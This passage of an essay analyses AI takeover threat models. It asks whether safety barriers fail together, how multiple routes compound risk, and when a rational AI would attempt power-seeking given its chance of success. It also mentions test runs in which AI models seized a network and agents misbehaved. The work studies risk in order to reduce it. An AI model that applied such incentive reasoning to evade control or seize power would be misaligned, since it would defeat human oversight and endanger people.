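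The most obvious way several barriers could fail together is through one very capable AI that is good at everything a takeover requires. GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence for this, since it took control of AISI's Zero Energy network in every run and is also among the best robot controllers. But skills don't all improve together, and Irregular's tests showed much more progress in breaking in than in staying hidden. A smarter model also doesn't immediately produce more humanoid robots, stronger robot hands or another chip factory. Barriers that depend on skill therefore seem likely to fail together, while those that depend on equipment are more independent, at least until AI speeds up manufacturing.

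The shared cause could also be human. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that protections that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. They consider the number of protections less informative than what they depend on. A war between great powers could have a similar effect by pushing several countries to drop their precautions at once.

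However, when one barrier fails, people can respond by strengthening the others. Carlsmith thinks people may see and contain a series of increasingly serious incidents, each of which could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. He notes that accidents led some countries to use much less nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons. AISI likewise tightened its test environment after its own agents misbehaved. If incidents regularly lead to such repairs, treating the barriers as independent overstates the risk. Carlsmith doesn't rely on these repairs, because AI may improve too quickly for people to learn from incidents, some failures may go unnoticed, and careful companies may lose business to careless ones.

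### More than one route

The other main reply to Steckler is that an AI needs only one route that works. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He thinks most possible futures end badly and that avoiding this requires a narrow and treacherous course. Both writers argue that many things must go right, Steckler for the AI and Soares for humanity.

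*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, makes the related argument that AI could have many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical skill, and that any one of them would be enough for it to outperform humans quickly. This may be right about scientific reasoning, but a single advantage may not be enough for a takeover, since a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer still has to wait for somebody to build the factory.

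How much risk extra routes add depends on whether they share barriers and causes. Suppose the earlier illustration had ten routes, each with three barriers of its own. If all the barriers are independent, each route has a 0.8 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 7.7 percent, nearly ten times as high. If the shared cause affects every barrier, a single route has about a 10 percent chance, and ten routes together have only a 20 percent chance. Nearly all of that risk comes from the times when the cause is present, and then one or two routes are usually enough for a success. More routes and a shared cause each raise the risk, but their effects partly overlap.

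Routes may also share a barrier. If every route fails when people notice in time, the total risk cannot exceed the chance that they don't, however many routes there are.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject any formula that multiplies the same list of factors for every route to takeover, because a zero for one factor would make the whole risk zero. For example, an AI with no tools can still affect the world if people act on what it writes. Showing that an AI lacks one ability therefore rules out only the routes that need it.

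*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions whether the barriers have to fail at the same time. It contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe, such as an open AI takeover, with one that builds up through smaller, connected disruptions until society crosses a critical threshold. The second type need not end with an AI in charge, but it shows why repairs matter. Suppose each of three independent barriers has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year. If people repair every failure by the end of the year, the chance that all three fail in the same year at least once in a decade is about 0.1 percent. Without repairs, the chance that all three have failed by the end of the decade is 6.5 percent.

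### If a takeover would not be easy

Carlsmith has since pointed out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and by many different paths. If that were true, physical barriers would hardly matter, because even an AI with little desire for control would have reason to take it, and blocking one path would leave it plenty of others.

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, recounts the distinction Carlsmith draws between "easy" power-seeking, in which a plan is very likely to succeed if the AI tries it, and power-seeking that is not easy. In the harder case, a rational AI would have to weigh what it could gain against what it would lose by failing. Let *p* be its chance of success, and let *S*, *F* and *B* be the value it places on success, on failure and on continuing to behave. An attempt is worthwhile only if:

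*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

If a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one 0 and good behavior 60, the AI should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 60 percent. A barrier that cut this chance from 90 to 50 percent would therefore remove the AI's reason to try. The same barrier could weaken for years without much effect, and the danger could then rise sharply once the chance passed 60 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the AI's goals. An AI that valued good behavior at only 5 would try with a 6 percent chance of success.

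Guarding each path is also more useful if only a few are workable, because blocking one of three removes a far larger share of the options than blocking one of a thousand.

This reasoning assumes that the AI judges its chances well, which Taylor doubts. He argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power even when it serves no further goal. A model may also be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. It could then carry out dangerous actions successfully as part of a plan that has no realistic chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from an AI that plans rationally. Strong physical barriers would still prevent a takeover by such a model, but they would not deter it from trying, and the attempt could do serious harm.

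### Evidence for access, coordination and recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. They want separate evidence that a failure could start, that it could spread, that people could not stop it, and that the result would be permanent.

Access is one barrier separate from skill. Solving difficult problems does not in itself give a model any physical, economic or political power, and the same model can be harmless in an isolated test and dangerous when connected to important systems. Zero Energy is mainly evidence of skill, since the models started with access they were not meant to have.

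Coordination matters for both humans and AIs. After a disaster, a society may still have its equipment and experts but be unable to send them where they are needed, so counting its repair crews would overstate its ability to respond. Many copies of an AI may also fail to work together reliably, so Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would be a formidable workforce only if a person or an AI could organize them.

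The third example is recovery, since a takeover has to last. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that people avoid permanent loss after one. If a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and people would avoid permanent loss in nine cases out of ten, the risk of permanent loss by this path is 1 percent. Any chance of losing control gradually, without a catastrophe, adds to that risk. The quick recovery from the 2025 Iberian blackout is encouraging, but nobody was trying to stop the recovery. A failure to recover within some fixed period also wouldn't prove that people never could.

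Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect a particular dangerous behavior in time and the chance that they stop it after detecting it. AISI's cyber ranges had no human defenders, so they cannot measure either probability.

### Means and motives

Even if we understood the physical barriers perfectly, we would not know whether an AI would want to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish an AI's ability to do something harmful from its tendency to do it, and the two need separate tests. The models in AISI's cyber ranges broke into networks because AISI told them to, so those tests measured ability, not tendency.

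The usual argument that an AI would seek power without being told to relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that none of the leading defenses of this idea establishes a version strong enough to show that AI systems would go as far as disempowering humanity. If so, the danger remains unproven, but this is not evidence that AI systems will be safe. An argument can fail even though its conclusion is true, and people may deliberately give an AI harmful goals.

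How strong the barriers are can affect whether an AI with given goals would act on them, as the calculation of its incentives shows, but we cannot infer those goals from the barriers. In Carlsmith's table, the step about the difficulty of making AI safe and the step that depends most on physical barriers each have a probability of 40 percent, and halving either would halve the overall probability.
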